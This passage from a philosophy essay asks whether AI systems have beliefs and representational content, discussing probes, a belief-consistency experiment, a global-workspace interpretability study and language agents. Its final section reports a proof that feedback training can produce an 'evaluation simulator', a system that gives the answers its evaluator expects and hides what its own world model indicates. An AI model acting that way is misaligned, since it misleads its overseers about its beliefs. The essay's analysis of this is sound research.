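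*MetaOthello* (2026) describes experiments with several versions of Othello, in which the same list of moves produces different boards depending on the rules. Similarly, Alf's words mean different things in the two communities because they use "arthritis" differently.

A supporter of teleosemantics can use training to explain much of this. Training strengthened the board state because that state helped the network predict legal moves, and nobody designed it or told the network what to track. In this respect the network is more like Dretske's learning animal than Dennett's drinks machine, whose builders knew what each of its states was for. But training rewarded correct predictions of symbols, so perhaps the state only has the function of tracking patterns in lists of symbols. If the network had moved discs on a real board and learned from the results, it would be easier to say that its states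 were about squares.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), argue that people look too hard at the inside of a system when they want to know what it means. In their view, someone can use the name of a person or an illness correctly while relying on poor clues, because a word's history and social setting help to fix what it stands for. They want to remove the specifically human details from theories that explain words this way and apply the rest to machines. They discuss an imaginary program that classifies loan applicants by risk. Its output could mean that an applicant is high risk, and not just that the applicant fits the combination of clues the program relies on, because of how people built and trained it for that purpose.

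On this view, the program is wrong about an applicant who looks risky but isn't, which seems the right result. But the outside facts that fix the content include what the program's makers intended, so a critic can say that the content is only derived. Cappelen and Dever's answer has to be that the content of our own words and thoughts also depends on other people, as it does in Burge's case of Alf. That answer defends the claim that the output has content, but it doesn't show that an internal state of the program has the same content.

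### A mistaken state or a broader one

Suppose photographs of horses usually activate a certain state in an image classifier, and a photograph of a cow in a dark field sometimes activates it too. We can't determine with a probe, or any other method that looks for what correlates with the state, whether it means "horse" and is sometimes activated by mistake or means "horse or cow at night". This is called the disjunction problem. More photographs won't help, because they only show more precisely what activates the state. Researchers who find that a state responds to several kinds of thing may conclude that it has several contents when it has only one and is sometimes activated by mistake.

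We could instead test what the network predicts. Suppose it can also generate pictures, and we have it draw the same scene in daylight. If it consistently draws a mane and a brown coat, it treated the cow as a horse, and the daylight photograph will show the error. If it draws horses half the time and horned, spotted animals the other half, the broader content fits better.

This is a better test than correlation, because we can compare the drawing with a photograph without first deciding what any internal state means. But we can't tell from a wrong drawing which state caused the error. The first state might have meant "horse or cow at night", and a later step might have wrongly narrowed that to a horse. To find out, researchers could suppress the first state and see whether the mane disappears, or feed it into other tasks and see whether they produce errors we would expect if it meant "horse".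 Even then, interpreting the state as "horse" or as "horse or donkey" would lead to the same predictions if the network had never learned how donkeys differ from horses.

Another answer is to ask what training favoured the state for, as teleosemantics would. But training improves a network's output as a whole. A thousand states whose contents don't match our concepts neatly could together produce excellent classifications, without any one of them having the function of detecting horses.

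Suppose a language model reads the start of a web page by people who think the earth is flat, and predicts that the next sentence will claim the earth is flat. That sentence is false, but the model has predicted the text correctly. If its only function is to predict text, it hasn't made a mistake. Companies usually train language models further, for instance by rewarding accurate answers to questions, and this may give some of the models' internal states the function of tracking the world as well as the text.

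### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein divide the question of whether language models have beliefs into two parts. They argue that the models have internal representations, because evidence from probes and similar methods indicates that they meet the main conditions in causal, structural and function-based theories of representation. They are less sure that the models have stable enough dispositions to act. Cappelen and Dever are more confident in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They argue that we should judge systems like ChatGPT by what they do, and that this is good evidence for a full range of beliefs, desires and intentions.

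Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested the dispositions directly. They gave language models 500 cases of each of three kinds. In one, the question was whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. In another, it was whether a certain player in a game of Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and in the third, which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. For every case, they used 16 separate prompts:

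- one asked for a probability as a number,
- two asked for a judgement of probability on a five-point scale,
- one asked for a simple decision, such as whether to test the patient, and
- twelve asked for decisions with stated odds, costs or thresholds.

These last twelve came in matching sets of three. Suppose a bet wins r points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. If the probability of disease is p, the average gain is pr − (1 − p), which is positive when

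p > 1/(r + 1).

With r = 2, it makes sense to bet if p is above one third. In two other versions of the question, Smolin and Wilder told the model to act if the probability was above one third, or told it that missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm. Someone with a definite degree of belief who wanted the best average result would give the same answer to all three versions. The other values of r were 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 20, 10 and 5 per cent.

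They then assumed that one hidden number, z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. The chance of a "yes" to decision prompt j depends on z as follows:

logit P(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z),

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and βⱼ is positive, so that a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. They estimated αⱼ and βⱼ for each prompt from one set of cases and used them for new ones. If αⱼ is 2.77 and βⱼ is 4, for example, the chance of a "yes" is about 6 per cent when z is 0.2, 50 per cent when z is one third, and 94 per cent when z is 0.5.

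For each new case, Smolin and Wilder worked out z from some of the answers and predicted the rest. They scored the predictions by how often they put two cases in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5. Predictions for highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and Smolin and Wilder summarise the scores for the most capable ones as above 0.90. Predictions for less capable models scored much lower. For the best models, the predictions remained accurate on kinds of case and ways of framing a decision that had played no part in the estimates. Adding a second hidden number didn't detectably improve the predictions.

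A model's stated probability was a good measure of z. For the best models, it alone gave over 90 per cent of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers together. If chance were 0.50, the full set scored 0.90 and the stated probability alone scored 0.87, the share would be 0.37/0.40, or 92.5 per cent. In weaker models, the stated probability was a worse measure. These models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent threshold. Their answers still rose and fell with z, so Smolin and Wilder suggest that even these models have something like degrees of belief, but don't hold them as probabilities.

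It is less clear what has the belief. In a further test, two models considered each case several times, each time reasoning before they gave a probability. About half of the variation in their answers to the same case depended on the reasoning they had just produced. The sentence "The model believes that this player is the werewolf" may therefore be true in one conversation and false in another, even though the network is the same.

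These results support ascribing beliefs on an interpretationist view, because one number, with fixed rules for using it, replaces a list of 16 separate answers, much as "bars" replaced a list of dots in Dennett's picture. They also fit a dispositionalist view. But Smolin and Wilder inferred z from the answers and did not find it inside a model. Many internal states might combine to produce the same pattern, as many small calculations produced the chess program's apparent fondness for its queen. As on the measurement account, z can describe a model accurately without being one of its internal states.

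The researchers also supplied the proposition when they took z to be the degree of belief that the patient has kidney disease. A model that tracked whether a doctor would diagnose kidney disease would answer nearly every prompt the same way, so z would fit just as well. A good fit also doesn't require the belief to be true, because a model could be equally sure of the wrong diagnosis in all 16 answers.

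### States that are ready to become words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study that examined models' internal states. Its main tool is the *Jacobian lens*, named after the mathematical term for a table of how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures how an activation pattern affects what the model eventually says, averaged over many contexts. If strengthening a pattern tends to make the model say "France" at some point, the lens labels the pattern "France", even when the model is saying something else.

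Gurnee and colleagues call the patterns they found this way the J-space. They report that the model can use the same pattern for many tasks. When the pattern for "France" is active, for example, the model can use it to name the capital, the currency or the continent. When the team blocked the J-space, the model still produced fluent text and recalled simple facts, but it lost its more demanding kinds of reasoning. This is better evidence than a probe alone could give, because the lens finds patterns by measuring their effects.

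The team compares the J-space to the *global workspace*, a theory of the human brain in which a small part of its activity becomes available for report and deliberate reasoning while the rest stays unconscious. Anthropic invited Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop that theory, to comment. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they describe the J-space as a reportable part of the activity in the model's middle layers. They add that the study was still changing while they discussed it with one of its authors, partly because of their questions, so their commentary isn't a fully independent check. Hugging Face's *J-Space* concludes that the results don't show whether Claude has experiences. Someone like Mendelovici, who thinks that content comes from experience or from ascribing content to oneself, would therefore need a further argument to accept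 the J-space as evidence of content.

A word isn't a proposition, so patterns with names like "France" need not form an inner sentence. We can't tell from an active pattern for "flat" whether the model takes the earth to be flat, denies it, or is describing what someone else thinks. The lens's labels are also limited to words the model can produce. If no English word expressed a pattern's content, the lens could at best label it with words close in meaning, as we do when we say that a dog is digging for a "bone".

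### Memories written in English

Some AI systems contain sentences. A *language agent* is a program that stores its observations, goals and plans as English text, and gives the relevant parts to a language model, which selects the next action. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini have argued that, on several leading theories, such agents have beliefs and desires. Suppose an agent controls a robot in a garden. Its memory contains "The cat is in the tree" and its goals include "Bring the cat down", so it fetches a ladder. If we delete the sentence about the cat from its memory, it searches the garden instead.

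When we say that this agent believes the cat is in the tree, our that-clause and its memory contain the same words. This avoids both the problems about format that arise for dogs and pigeons and Cynthia's problem of choosing among a billion sentences, at least for what the agent has written down. For a representationalist, this is about as clear a case as there could be of an internal state that plays the right causal role.

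However, the same words don't guarantee the same content. Suppose the program that describes the robot's surroundings writes "horse" whenever it detects a horse or a donkey, and the robot treats both animals alike. When the robot meets a donkey, it stores "There is a horse in the field." This case is like the child's, except that the internal state is itself an English sentence. That sentence is false by English usage, but perhaps accurate if judged by its role in the robot.

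If we replaced "horse" with "zup" in the robot's memory and everywhere in its programs, the robot would behave exactly as before, which suggests that English usage plays no part in what the state means to it. But the language model learned to use "horse" from a vast amount of English text. That is how it learned that horses eat hay, and why it would probably stop calling an animal a horse if someone pointed out that it was a donkey. Alf similarly accepts correction from his doctor, so Burge's reasons for taking Alf's words literally also give some support for taking the model's words literally.

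Vincent Müller doubts that the symbols in a computer represent anything *for the computer*. In *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems* (2009), he presents a dilemma for the view that thinking is computing with symbols. If the symbols already have meanings, we need to explain where those meanings came from. If they don't, the system has no thoughts or intentions yet, so it can't give them meanings. Searle would say that the words in a robot's memory have derived intentionality, like any other English words.

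The second half of the dilemma assumes that a system must intend to give its symbols meaning. According to teleosemantics, evolution and learning can give states meaning without any such intention, and training a network might too. A supporter of Müller can answer that a robot has nothing at stake, whereas a beaver that dives for no reason wastes energy it needs. This difference is a reason to doubt that the robot's states have functions of their own. If they don't, "the robot believes that the cat is in the tree" can still truly describe its dispositions, but the sentence in its memory would mean something only to us.

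### Training a system to report its beliefs

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) contains a proof that one way of training a system to tell us what it believes can fail. The paper calls an answer *truthful* if it is true, and *honest* if it gives the value that the system's own model of the world makes most probable. For example, a football referee who wrongly thinks his linesmen have taken bribes may ignore a correct report from them and make an honest but untruthful decision.

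In the main example, developers train a system to say whether pieces of code are correct. An evaluator checks the answers and rewards those that match its own best judgement. During training, the evaluator never makes a mistake. Later, the system receives code with a fault so subtle that the evaluator would miss it.

| | Code used in training | Code with a subtle fault |
|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator would say | The right answer | "Correct" |
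| What an honest, capable system says | The right answer | "Incorrect" |
| What an *evaluation simulator* says | The right answer | "Correct" |

An evaluation simulator always gives the answer it predicts the evaluator would give. The honest system and the simulator both earn the full reward throughout training. Friedl and colleagues assume that the training method is *indifferent* between systems that do equally well in training, meaning that it may produce any of them, including the simulator. They also prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, a sufficiently capable system will become a simulator, because only a simulator would earn the full reward.

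The paper's abstract states that no training strategy based on behavioural feedback alone is certain to produce an honest system, but the theorem covers only indifferent strategies. A real training method might favour some systems over others, perhaps because they are simpler, and the proof doesn't establish whether that would help the honest system or the simulator. It shows that dishonesty is possible but doesn't show how likely it is. Friedl and colleagues suggest that researchers could use what they find inside a system to improve the feedback, but researchers would first have to know what the system's states represent.

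The proof also assumes that the sentence and the state match. Friedl and colleagues assume that the system's model of the world has the same variables as the world itself, and that each question picks out one of those variables in a language the system shares with its developers, so that "Is this code correct?" means the same to everyone. They acknowledge that without these assumptions it is hard even to define an honest answer, because a question might concern a variable that matches nothing in the system's model. The robot would have this problem if its model had only one category for horses and donkeys, and someone pointed at the donkey and asked whether it was a horse. "Yes" would report the robot's state as well as English allows, but it would be wrong.
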